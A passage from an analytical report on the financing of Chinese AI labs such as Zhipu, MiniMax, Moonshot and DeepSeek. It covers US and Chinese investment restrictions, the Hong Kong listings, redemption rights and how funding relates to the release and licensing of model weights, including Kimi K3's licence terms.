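| Treasury rule, models above 10²³ operations | Investment | Legal with notification | Legal |
| Treasury rule, models above 10²⁵ operations | Investment | Illegal | Legal |
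| Entity List | Exports to the company | Illegal if the Treasury rule covers its AI work | Legal |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | US defence contracts | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Trading in the company's securities | Illegal if the Treasury rule covers its AI work | Illegal |
| Treasury's main sanctions list | Almost all dealings | Illegal | Illegal |

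The Pentagon's list of Chinese military-linked companies does not itself ban investment. Tencent and CATL, DeepSeek's two largest outside investors, were already on it when Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, as Han reported in *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to China military-linked firms*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) warns that companies on the Pentagon list face a higher risk of being added to the Treasury's military-industrial list, which would also bar US investors from buying their publicly traded shares.

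About 63% of the CNY3.54 billion that Zhipu's known public investors supplied came in 2024, before the company was added to the Entity List, so the listing is probably not the main reason for its reliance on Chinese public money. The Treasury had announced its investment rule by then, and the rule may already have discouraged American funds. But Chinese cities had their own reasons to invest, and Zhipu might have taken their money even without the rule.

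### The disputes over DeepSeek and Kimi K3

DeepSeek came close to joining Zhipu on the Entity List. A US interagency committee approved adding it and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with China, according to Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and trying to get advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to Malay Mail (2026).

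A listing would probably have little effect on DeepSeek's funding, because its known investors are Chinese and US law does not bind them. It would have more effect on DeepSeek's supply of American chips and software, which the company has partly replaced with Huawei's.

Moonshot has more to lose. In July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused it of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of building K3 by "distilling" Anthropic's Fable model, or training on its outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering a trade blacklisting and sanctions, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Commerce Department began investigating Chinese labs' access to chips, but *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that an official described talks about listing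 Moonshot as preliminary. No Chinese AI lab was among the November additions.

If the US added Moonshot to the Entity List, US investors could still buy its shares once they were trading. Full sanctions would bar them from buying, force Goldman Sachs to stop working on the listing, and end Moonshot's talks with the American cloud companies.

The accusations did not deter Moonshot's investors. Within days, the company closed a US$3.5 billion round at a US$35 billion valuation, after first seeking only US$1 billion to US$2 billion, according to a Bloomberg story republished as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. Some investors had probably committed before Kratsios spoke, so this is weak evidence about the threat's effect. The October round at US$50 billion is better evidence, because investors had had months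 to consider the threat.

### China's unwritten rule on offshore companies

The China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* (2023) require companies to clear an overseas listing with the commission even if their holding company is offshore. The measures did not outlaw red chips or VIEs, and no later published rule appears to do so either.

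The commission made the 2026 change through guidance to individual companies. It began blocking some red-chip listings in January, the same month MiniMax listed its Cayman company. In March it confirmed that it had told some companies to unwind their offshore structures, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). Companies can ask for an exception, but lawyers told the Financial Times that easier fundraising is not a strong enough reason.

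Only one red chip reportedly received clearance to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). The fall may have been smaller than this comparison suggests, though still steep. Another law firm's figures, cited by Khaleej Times, imply about 26 approvals for companies with offshore structures in all of 2025, or six or seven a quarter.

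Officials and their advisers have given different reasons for the change. The commission said it wanted to curb low-quality listings, but that hardly explains why it would apply the policy to Moonshot. People who knew about the discussions told Reuters that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was worried about how red-chip companies used the money they raised. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* quoted advisers who thought officials might also want to discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries.

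There is more direct evidence for that last motive. In April 2026 the planning agency told several companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). ByteDance reportedly received a similar instruction about existing shareholders selling to Americans. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters noted in The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify the story. The reported limit applies to American money, not to investors from the Gulf, Europe or Singapore.

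On 27 April the planning agency also used a formal power, blocking Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, and ordering the companies to undo the deal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the security review rules that took effect in 2021. For technology companies, those rules cover foreign investors who gain a majority stake or significant influence. A small passive stake would normally fall outside them, so the informal guidance restricts ordinary venture investment more than the formal rules do.

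### Moving Moonshot onshore

In May 2026, Moonshot told its shareholders that it would begin dismantling its red-chip structure (Bloomberg Law, *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO*, 2026). It filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing about four months later. Sacra, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in November Moonshot was still deactivating its Cayman company and transferring investors' stakes to its main Chinese company. So Moonshot evidently had to start restructuring before it applied, but did not have to finish.

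Matching the Chinese share register to what investors own offshore is the difficult part. Caixin reported that Yang Zhilin, the founder, held about 79% of Moonshot's onshore company. But a VIE's contracts pass control and profits to the offshore company, where the investors hold their shares, so his onshore stake did not entitle him to 79% of Moonshot's value. Each investor has to exchange its Cayman shares for Chinese ones and renegotiate its exit and redemption rights. Employees with share options have to do the same. An American investor might also need to check whether the exchange counts as a new purchase under the Treasury's rule.

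In the process, foreign investors become subject to a 12-month ban on selling after the listing and to Chinese exchange controls that can make it harder to take money out. Caixin estimated that a full unwinding would take six to twelve months, plus regulatory reviews. A company that misses its listing deadline while waiting for a regulator may trigger its investors' redemption rights, and one lawyer told the Financial Times that it could also face a change of control.

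### Has foreign money gone?

American funds are probably putting almost no new private money into the leading labs, because the US and Chinese governments both restrict such investment. But the labs still have some foreign funding.

MiniMax's listing is the clearest counterexample. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and South Korea's Mirae Asset committed in advance to buy shares, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO*. According to unnamed sources cited in PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*, other buyers included Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, Norway's oil fund manager Norges Bank Investment Management, and the British fund managers Baillie Gifford and Schroders.

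The amounts are small next to the largest private rounds. Even if foreigners had bought every share in MiniMax's US$619 million offering, they would have invested about 4% of what DeepSeek raised in October. But Chinese fund managers may also be investing foreign money. IDG Capital and Boyu, for example, both invested in DeepSeek, and public records of the round do not identify who invested in their funds.

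### Who gains influence

Foreign investors who can buy only listed shares have fewer ways to influence a lab than venture funds do, because they cannot negotiate a board seat or a veto. US law also leaves American investors almost no private leverage over a Chinese lab's safety work. An American fund with shares in MiniMax may vote and nominate a director, but it would lose the exception for listed shares if its investment came with the right to appoint one. The same would probably apply to a private veto over model releases or a contractual right to demand safety tests.

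Moving onshore spares state investors the extra approvals they need to hold shares through an offshore company, a requirement Caixin described in discussing the rival lab StepFun. China Mobile joined a Moonshot round in May, the same month Moonshot announced its restructuring, though nobody has shown that one led to the other. At DeepSeek, the national AI fund kept its voting rights and was not subject to the lock-up, according to Fortune (2026).

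Chinese regulators also have more control over investors' exits. *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the securities commission said in June 2026 it would let developers of large AI models use a listing route for unprofitable companies on Shanghai's STAR Market. Moonshot is reportedly considering listing in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong. Either listing needs the commission's clearance, so a lab has good reason to avoid annoying the authorities in the year before it lists, whoever its shareholders are.

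The restrictions should also give Alibaba, Tencent and other large Chinese investors more bargaining power, because labs have fewer alternatives. But there is little sign of this at the most sought-after labs. Moonshot's valuation rose from US$20 billion in May to US$50 billion in October while it was moving onshore, and DeepSeek turned investors away. The loss of foreign bidders would matter more to a weaker lab, or to any lab if the autumn's fall in AI shares made Chinese investors cautious too.

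## Stock market listings and what public shareholders can demand

Zhipu and MiniMax began trading in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, respectively, while each was spending several times its revenue on research. A listing lets a lab raise money from almost anyone with a brokerage account, including Americans whom US law bars from its private rounds. It also cancels some of earlier investors' strongest rights.

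### Why labs with large losses went public

Labs spend most of their research money on computing. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had revenue of CNY191 million and spent CNY1.6 billion on research and development, including CNY1.15 billion on computing services, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). In the first nine months of that year, MiniMax spent about 79% of its research budget on rented computing for training, based on figures in its draft prospectus. Banks are reluctant to lend for this, since a failed training run leaves nothing they could sell. At the end of September 2025, MiniMax owed banks only US$19.1 million, while investors had put in about US$1.56 billion.

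MiniMax had US$1.05 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to last about three years at the US$27.9 million a month it expected to use. But it planned to increase its spending to US$92.6 million a month by July 2026, and at that rate the same reserves would have lasted 11 months.

Private investors could have paid for some of this, but China has few private funds that can put hundreds of millions of dollars into a late round, and American funds were mostly shut out. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot nonetheless argued in a letter to staff on 31 December 2025 that the private market remained more efficient for AI startups. Moonshot had just raised more than US$500 million and had over CNY10 billion in cash.

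Yang was probably right about Moonshot, whose private valuation rose to US$50 billion within a year. Zhipu had fewer options. Its business had suffered from DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and its workforce had shrunk from about 1,000 to about 800 by the middle of that year.

### The right to ask for the money back

Redemption rights gave the labs another reason to list. Suppose an investor pays CNY1 billion for shares in a lab, and the contract lets the investor demand the money back with 8% simple interest if the lab has not listed within five years. If the lab misses the deadline, the investor can demand CNY1.4 billion, but the lab has probably already spent the original investment on chips and salaries. The investor could then offer more time in exchange for cheaper shares or a veto.

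MiniMax's early investors held convertible redeemable preferred shares, which the company had to buy back if certain events occurred, so it recorded them as debt. It revalued the shares regularly and counted each increase in value as a loss. If investors paid US$100 million for shares that were later worth US$150 million, MiniMax would report a US$50 million loss without spending anything.

| MiniMax's redeemable shares, end of September 2025 | US$ million |
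| --- | --- |
| Paid in by investors, 2021 to 2025 (estimate) | 1,558 |
| Increases in value, recorded as losses | 764 |
| Total recorded as a debt | 2,321 |

These increases made up US$313 million of the US$512 million that MiniMax lost in the first nine months of 2025. Excluding them, as well as the costs of staff shares and the listing, it lost US$186 million.

When MiniMax listed, its 171.4 million preferred shares automatically became ordinary shares, so the debt disappeared without MiniMax paying anyone. The shares were worth about US$3.6 billion at the offer price, which accounts for nearly all of the US$3.73 billion in short-term liabilities that MiniMax reported for the end of 2025, nine days before it listed. A reader who mistook those liabilities for ordinary borrowing would have thought MiniMax was insolvent.

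Zhipu's accounts follow the same international standards, which treat a company's promise to buy back its own shares as a liability. Zhipu, registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology, lost about CNY4.7 billion in 2025 (Simply Wall St, *Knowledge Atlas Technology (SEHK:2513) Revenue Growth Contrasts With Deepening EPS Losses*, 2026). That was CNY1.5 billion more than it spent on research, and revaluing such promises may explain part of the gap.

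Redemption rights probably did not force MiniMax to list when it did. Its investors' shares were worth more than twice what they had paid, so few would have preferred a refund with interest. But listing while prices were high removed the risk that a fall in AI valuations would make refunds attractive. MiniMax did not have enough cash to repay even the original US$1.56 billion.

### Hong Kong's route for companies without profits

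A company without profits normally needs revenue of at least HK$500 million to list on Hong Kong's main board. Neither lab had that much in 2024. Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, introduced in 2023, gives "specialist technology" companies, including AI developers, another way to list.

Chapter 18C sets a lower revenue threshold of HK$250 million. A company that meets it counts as "commercial". One below it can still list as "pre-commercial" if it has a higher expected market value, has enough cash for at least a year, and spends a larger share of its budget on research. Founders of a pre-commercial company cannot sell shares for two years after listing, compared with one year at a commercial company. Experienced outside investors must already own a substantial stake in either type of company, so the exchange partly relies on their judgement.

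MiniMax's 2024 revenue of US$30.5 million (about HK$238 million) fell just short of the threshold, so the company listed as pre-commercial. Zhipu's revenue of CNY312 million met it. In 2025, MiniMax's revenue rose to about HK$616 million, and by early April 2026 the exchange had reclassified the company as commercial, according to a notice indexed in FinancialReports' *MiniMax Group Inc*. MiniMax then dropped the "P" that had marked its stock name as pre-commercial.

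### The January offerings

MiniMax took just over four years from its founding to its listing, possibly faster than any other AI company, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Amount raised before costs | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.2 billion, or about HK$4.8 billion with extra shares |
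| Value of the company at the offer price | About HK$51 billion | About HK$50 billion |
| Cornerstone investors' commitments | HK$2.98 billion | US$349 million (HK$2.7 billion) |
| Planned spending on research | 70%, through 2028 | About 90%, over five years |

MiniMax planned to sell 25.4 million shares, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). The table's higher total comes from later reports of a US$619 million offering, which is consistent with a 15% increase in the number of shares.

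Cornerstone investors agreed to buy well over half of each offering. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* reported MiniMax's cornerstone total and listed its backers as international funds, technology companies, Chinese institutions and industrial partners. Cornerstone investors usually accept a six-month lock-up in return for a guaranteed allocation. Their commitments reassure other buyers but leave few shares trading at first, so modest buying can move the price sharply.

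Small investors applied for 1,159 times as many Zhipu shares as were initially set aside for them. For MiniMax the figure was 1,837 times, and only 2.81% of those who applied for the minimum number of shares got any, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service.

The sums were small relative to the labs' research costs. Zhipu's 70% came to about CNY2.6 billion after listing costs, less than it spent on research in 2025. MiniMax expected to keep HK$3.8 billion after listing costs, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. The research portion would be about US$88 million a year if spread evenly over five years, roughly a third of its 2025 research spending. Both labs were therefore likely to need more money soon.

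### The July fundraising

The first lock-ups ended in early July. Chan (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* that US$11.5 billion of shares were about to become available for sale, at the start of a record wave of lock-up expiries in Hong Kong. Zhipu's cornerstone investors had paid HK$116.20 a share and could now sell at about HK$1,825, nearly 16 times as much. Its other pre-listing shareholders had to wait until January 2027.

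Both labs raised money within days. Zhipu arranged to sell 19.78 million new shares to at least six professional or institutional investors at HK$1,588 each, about 13% below the market price on 8 July, according to Public Technologies (2026). It expected to receive HK$31.41 billion for 4.25% of the company, over seven times what it had raised in January for about 8.5%. That would pay for more than eight years of research at its 2025 rate of spending.

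MiniMax got worse terms. Its shares fell 18% to HK$297.40 on 9 July, the first trading day after the lock-up, according to The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue HK$6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds*. The following week it sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each for about HK$9.5 billion, and a subsidiary issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. The two deals raised about HK$16 billion, more than three times the January total.

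MiniMax's bondholders can exchange their bonds for shares at HK$335 each, according to the sales documents reported by The Standard. If they all did so, MiniMax would issue about 19.4 million shares and owe nothing on the bonds. If the share price is still below HK$335 when the bonds fall due in 2027, bondholders will want to be repaid in cash.

On 7 December the shares were at HK$175.20 and would have had to rise 91% to make conversion worthwhile. Repaying the bonds would cost MiniMax about US$830 million, or 40% of the money it raised in July. The listing freed MiniMax from investors' old redemption rights, but the bonds put it under much of the same pressure, now with a fixed repayment date.

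In June, shareholders authorised MiniMax to issue new shares equal to 20% of the company, or about 63 million. The placement and the shares reserved for the bonds used up nearly nine tenths of that, so MiniMax soon asked shareholders for permission to issue more.

### The autumn fall and the December rebound

| | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price, January | 116.20 | 165 |
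| Highest price | 2,980 (22 June) | 1,330 (March) |
| July placement | 1,588 | 268 |
| Late November | 323.60 (20 November) | 87.40 (25 November) |
| Change from the offer price | +178% | −47% |
| Change from the placement price | −80% | −67% |

Both companies' shares fell more than 10% on 15 October, one of several sharp drops during the wider sell-off in AI stocks. The shares that investors bought for HK$31.41 billion in Zhipu's July placement were worth HK$6.4 billion by 20 November. Zhipu keeps the money it raised, so the fall does not directly affect its research.

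Another fundraising at HK$323.60 a share would dilute existing shareholders much more, though. To raise HK$31.41 billion, Zhipu would have to issue about 97 million new shares, or 17% of the enlarged company. That is more than 20% of its existing shares, the usual limit under a yearly authority to issue shares.

Prices turned again on the morning of 4 December, when MiniMax rose 48% and Zhipu 20%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). MiniMax had launched its M4 model the day before. Investors had worried that Chinese labs could not get enough computing power, as 财新网 reported, and M4 can run on Chinese chips. But it was not trained on them, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), so the launch only partly addresses that concern.

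MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, according to 伊. Funds that track the index now have to hold MiniMax's shares, so they provide steady demand but can't threaten to sell if they dislike a decision.

### Who lists next

Zhipu began the preparatory process for listing on Shanghai's STAR Market in April 2025, but switched to Hong Kong after the securities regulator gave it no feedback. It still plans to sell shares on the mainland. In June 2026, 每日经济新闻 reported expectations that mainland listings by Zhipu and MiniMax would speed up. Zhipu's share price has since fallen sharply, so a mainland sale would probably raise much less than it would have in June.

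Moonshot was negotiating its July round at a valuation of US$30 billion, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong with Kimi* (2026). The round closed at US$35 billion. Moonshot then applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong at the start of September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026).

Reports differ on how much Moonshot wants to raise. *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026) gave US$3 billion and named Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the Chinese investment bank CICC as advisers. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) gave up to US$5 billion. At Moonshot's latest private valuation of US$50 billion, the raise would be between 6% and 10% of the company.

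Public investors may not accept Moonshot's US$50 billion valuation, which is about 167 times its annualised revenue of about US$300 million in June. MiniMax, at its 7 December price, was worth about 34 times its annualised first-half revenue. At that multiple, Moonshot would be worth about US$10 billion. The comparison is rough, because Moonshot's sales have probably grown since Kimi K3 came out in July, and faster growth justifies a higher multiple. Still, the gap is wide enough that some of Moonshot's newest investors could lose money on the listing.

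DeepSeek is at an earlier stage. In July it was aiming to finish its accounts by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027 and list in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. 金融界 reported that in September Citic Securities was examining the company's business and finances but had not yet signed the formal agreement to prepare it for listing. Before a company can apply, mainland rules require a broker to coach its managers under a regulator's supervision, which usually takes several months. An application in 2026 looks unlikely, then, unless the coaching began soon after September.

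TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) and 金融界 both relied on Reuters, so they don't independently confirm DeepSeek's reported plan to list. A prospectus would give the public its first audited figures for DeepSeek's revenue and research costs.

### What public shareholders can demand

Public shareholders' rights come from company law and the exchange's rules.

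- Information: a company listed in Hong Kong must publish results twice a year and promptly disclose news that would significantly affect its share price. A serious security breach could qualify.
- Votes: shareholders elect directors and decide each year how many new shares the board may issue.
- Proposals: under Chinese company law, shareholders who together own 1% of Zhipu can put a resolution to a shareholders' meeting. On 20 November, a 1% stake cost about HK$1.5 billion. At MiniMax, holders of 10% can call a meeting, but the founder's extra votes would defeat most resolutions he opposed.
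- Compensation: investors can sue the company and its directors over false or misleading statements in a prospectus.

None of these lets outside shareholders set a lab's research plans or decide when it releases a model. A fund that dislikes the plans will usually sell its shares, which hurts the lab if it needs to raise money or pays its staff partly in shares.

Analysts add to the pressure by publishing forecasts of a lab's revenue and losses, which investors compare with the results. Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025, but growth slowed during the year. First-half revenue was more than four times that of the same period in 2024, while second-half revenue doubled to CNY533 million. Private investors might ignore one slower half-year, but analysts have to decide whether to lower their forecasts.

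The latest full-year results show how far revenue still is from covering research.

| Lab and year | Revenue | Research and development | Research spending per 1 of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax, 2023 | US$3.5 million | US$70 million | 20.2 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | US$30.5 million | US$189 million | 6.2 |
| MiniMax, 2025 | US$79 million | US$253 million | 3.2 |
| Zhipu, 2024 | CNY312 million | About CNY2.2 billion | 7.0 |
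| Zhipu, 2025 | CNY724 million | CNY3.18 billion | 4.4 |

Both labs increased research spending but narrowed the gap by increasing revenue faster. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 48% higher than in all of 2025, and Zhipu reported a smaller loss for that half-year.

In the first nine months of 2025, before it listed, MiniMax spent 26% less on selling and marketing than a year earlier, while its revenue rose 175%. Its consumer apps brought in 71% of that revenue but only 14% of gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of running the services). The rest of the gross profit came from business customers, mostly companies paying to use its models. Shareholders who want profits would therefore have reason to favour the business side.

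There is little sign so far that shareholders have pushed either lab away from research. Tang Jie played down short-term returns in July, but Zhipu raised enough money that month for years of research, so his statement is weak evidence of how the lab would act if money were short.

### What the prospectuses disclose about AI risk

The most prominent warnings in MiniMax's prospectus are about losing money. MiniMax warned on the cover that technology companies like it are hard to value and may be overpriced, that a pre-commercial company is more likely to fail if it cannot raise enough money or earn enough revenue, and that the founder's interests may differ from those of other shareholders. The exchange requires warnings of this kind, so they are weak evidence of how MiniMax judges its risks.

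The financial chapter mentions AI regulation only briefly, listing it with economic trends and competition among the general conditions that affect results. But about 73% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China, including 20% from the United States, so foreign regulators could seriously harm the company. Talkie and its Chinese version Xingye, apps in which users chat with AI characters, brought in 35% of revenue, and tighter rules for companion chatbots would directly affect them.

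Copyright is another risk. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in the United States, alleging that its Hailuo video service copied their characters. Hailuo brought in nearly a third of MiniMax's revenue that year up to September.

Zhipu's main regulatory problem is that it is on the US Entity List. It also needs Chinese approval for its public services, and first received that approval in August 2023.

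A prospectus has to cover anything that could significantly reduce the value of the shares, so a lab must disclose a model's dangers if they could lead to a ban, a lawsuit or a loss of customers. Hong Kong's rules do not require a lab to publish tests of whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Shareholders also have less financial reason to ask for those tests if an accident would mostly hurt people outside the company.

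## How funding affects whether model weights are released

A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies sell the same model, and it can't take the files back. Investors who hope to earn money from the lab's sales might object to publication. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have published the weights of many of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a range, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under various licences. The common MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow almost any use, including selling the model. Other licences restrict commercial use, so a lab can publish its weights and still stop competitors from making money with them.

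### Four hypotheses

Investors could affect releases in several ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

- A shareholder with a cloud business gains when a lab gives its model away, because users still have to rent servers to run it. If this matters, Alibaba's Qwen team and the labs that Alibaba and Tencent back should publish their models under permissive licences.
- State investors want Chinese companies and public bodies to use AI widely, preferably on Chinese chips. Published weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines and let chip makers adapt their products to it. The labs with the most state money should then be the most open.
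- A founder whose investors have no votes can give weights away even if the investors lose money. DeepSeek should therefore stay open after taking outside money, as long as Liang Wenfeng wants it to.
- Public shareholders want customers to pay for access. Labs that have listed, or soon will, should keep models closed, publish them late or restrict commercial use.

### Major releases since January 2025

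The table covers selected important models. Some of the Kimi dates come from company blogs, Miraflow and Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026). The terms for MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.6-Plus are less certain than the rest because they come from a blogger's post, *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning.

| Date | Model | Weights and licence | Funding at the time |
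| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Same day, MIT | High-Flyer's profits |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Same day, Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's budget |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Same day, MIT plus a rule on displaying the name | Platform companies and venture funds |
| July 2025 | Zhipu GLM-4.5 | Same day, MIT | Two months after its last private rounds |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed | Alibaba's budget |
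| October 2025 | MiniMax M2 | Same day, MIT | Ten weeks before listing |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open, same display rule | Just after a round of over US$500 million |
| Spring 2026 | MiniMax M2.7 | Open, but commercial use needs written permission | After listing |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen 3.6-Plus | Closed | Alibaba's budget |
| June 2026 | Kimi K2.7-Code | Same day, modified MIT | A month after China Mobile invested |
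| June 2026 | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | Open | Five months after listing |
| By July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Open | Around the time of the first outside round |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | After 11 days, with a contract required for large hosts | US$3.5 billion round, listing planned |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Promised for later | Alibaba's budget |
| October 2026 | Zhipu GLM-5.3 | Open | Nine months after listing |
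| December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | Launched as an open model | Five months after raising about US$2 billion |

### Did listings or new investors change the policy?

The two listed labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, made different choices about releasing their models. MiniMax let anyone sell M2 but required written permission for commercial use of M2.7, as the hypothesis about public shareholders predicts. Zhipu, which listed a day before MiniMax, kept publishing its main models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that people could download GLM-5.3 in October, after Zhipu's shares had fallen far from their peak.

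What each lab sells may explain the difference better than who owns it. Before Zhipu went public, it earned most of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines. A bank that downloads GLM for free may still pay Zhipu to install, adapt and maintain it. MiniMax made most of its gross profit from business customers, mainly through its API. A cloud company that hosts MiniMax's model for less competes with MiniMax's most profitable business. Zhipu's API sales are growing fast, so it may soon face the same competition.

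Moonshot's licensing also weakens the case that listing itself leads labs to restrict their releases. The company added a condition to the MIT licence in July 2025, more than a year before applying to list, and imposed much stricter terms on K3 while still private. It was preparing to list by then, so the expectations of future shareholders may have played a part, but the need for revenue to cover a large computing bill could also explain the stricter terms.

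There is no sign that DeepSeek became less open after the June round. V4 is weak evidence, because DeepSeek must have trained most or all of it before the money arrived. In October, DeepSeek completed a government registration for publishing models openly and licensing them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). This is better evidence, because a company that planned to close its models would have had less reason to register.

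This is consistent with the hypothesis about founder control, but Yan Junjie also controls MiniMax's votes, and his lab still restricted M2.7. A founder with control can choose openness but may not want to. Liang had no outside investors to consult when he published R1's weights, so his own preference is probably the main reason DeepSeek is open.

### Qwen, open and closed

Alibaba is the best test of whether cloud revenue encourages labs to release weights, because it owns both a lab and a cloud business. It has released the weights of many Qwen models, and Webster (2026) suggested in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that their users might send more business to Chinese cloud companies. But Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max or Qwen 3.6-Plus.

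This makes commercial sense because anyone can run an open-weight model on Amazon's servers as easily as on Alibaba's, so Alibaba gets only part of the extra demand for computing. If a model is available only from Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba gets all of that demand and can also charge for the model. The cloud hypothesis therefore better explains the release of smaller models, which attract developers who may pay for a larger one later.

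In July 2026, Alibaba made an exception for a very large model. Three days after K3's launch, it previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Alibaba's ownership and funding had not changed in those three days. The most likely reason is competition, since it is hard to charge much for a closed model when a rival is about to give away one of similar quality.

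### How Moonshot released Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in some reports), at first only through its own services. Over the next two days, requests nearly reached the limits of its computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers and reserved its capacity for existing ones.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, so most companies would find it hard to run K3 themselves. Willison (2026) found in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were already offering it on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, US$3 per million input tokens and US$15 per million output tokens.

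The delay gave Moonshot an 11-day monopoly on a very popular model. By the end of July, Moonshot's daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch, according to a person cited in *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. Nearly all of that growth came before anyone else could host K3. But Moonshot may not have planned the delay for this reason, because hosts needed time to prepare for such a large model. The cloud company Modal worked with Moonshot so that it could offer K3 on the day the weights came out.

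### The licence and the hosting talks

The *Kimi K3 License* from Moonshot AI starts with broad permission to use, change and sell the software, then adds two commercial conditions.

- A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3, if it and its affiliates have total revenue above US$20 million in any 12 months.
- A product that uses K3 must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or US$20 million in monthly revenue.

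Neither condition applies to a company that uses K3 only internally, or to anyone who gets it from Moonshot or a certified partner. A carmaker with US$50 billion in revenue could therefore run K3 for its own engineers without paying. A cloud company with revenue of US$25 million would need a contract even if only US$10,000 of that came from K3, because the threshold counts all revenue. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

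Without this condition, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could have downloaded K3 and sold access to it without paying Moonshot. Instead, they began negotiating with Moonshot, which wants up to 30% of what they earn from K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarised an August Reuters report. The 30% is Moonshot's opening position and does not appear in the licence. The two sides had not yet agreed how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot would receive or how to audit the number of tokens sold, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*.

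Suppose a customer buys 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens from Amazon at Moonshot's prices. The bill is US$60, half for input and half for output. If Moonshot's share is 30%, it receives US$18 and leaves US$42, from which Amazon pays for the chips and electricity. Moonshot would earn more by serving this customer itself if its own computing cost less than US$42. But on 19 July it had to turn customers away, and it earned nothing from them.

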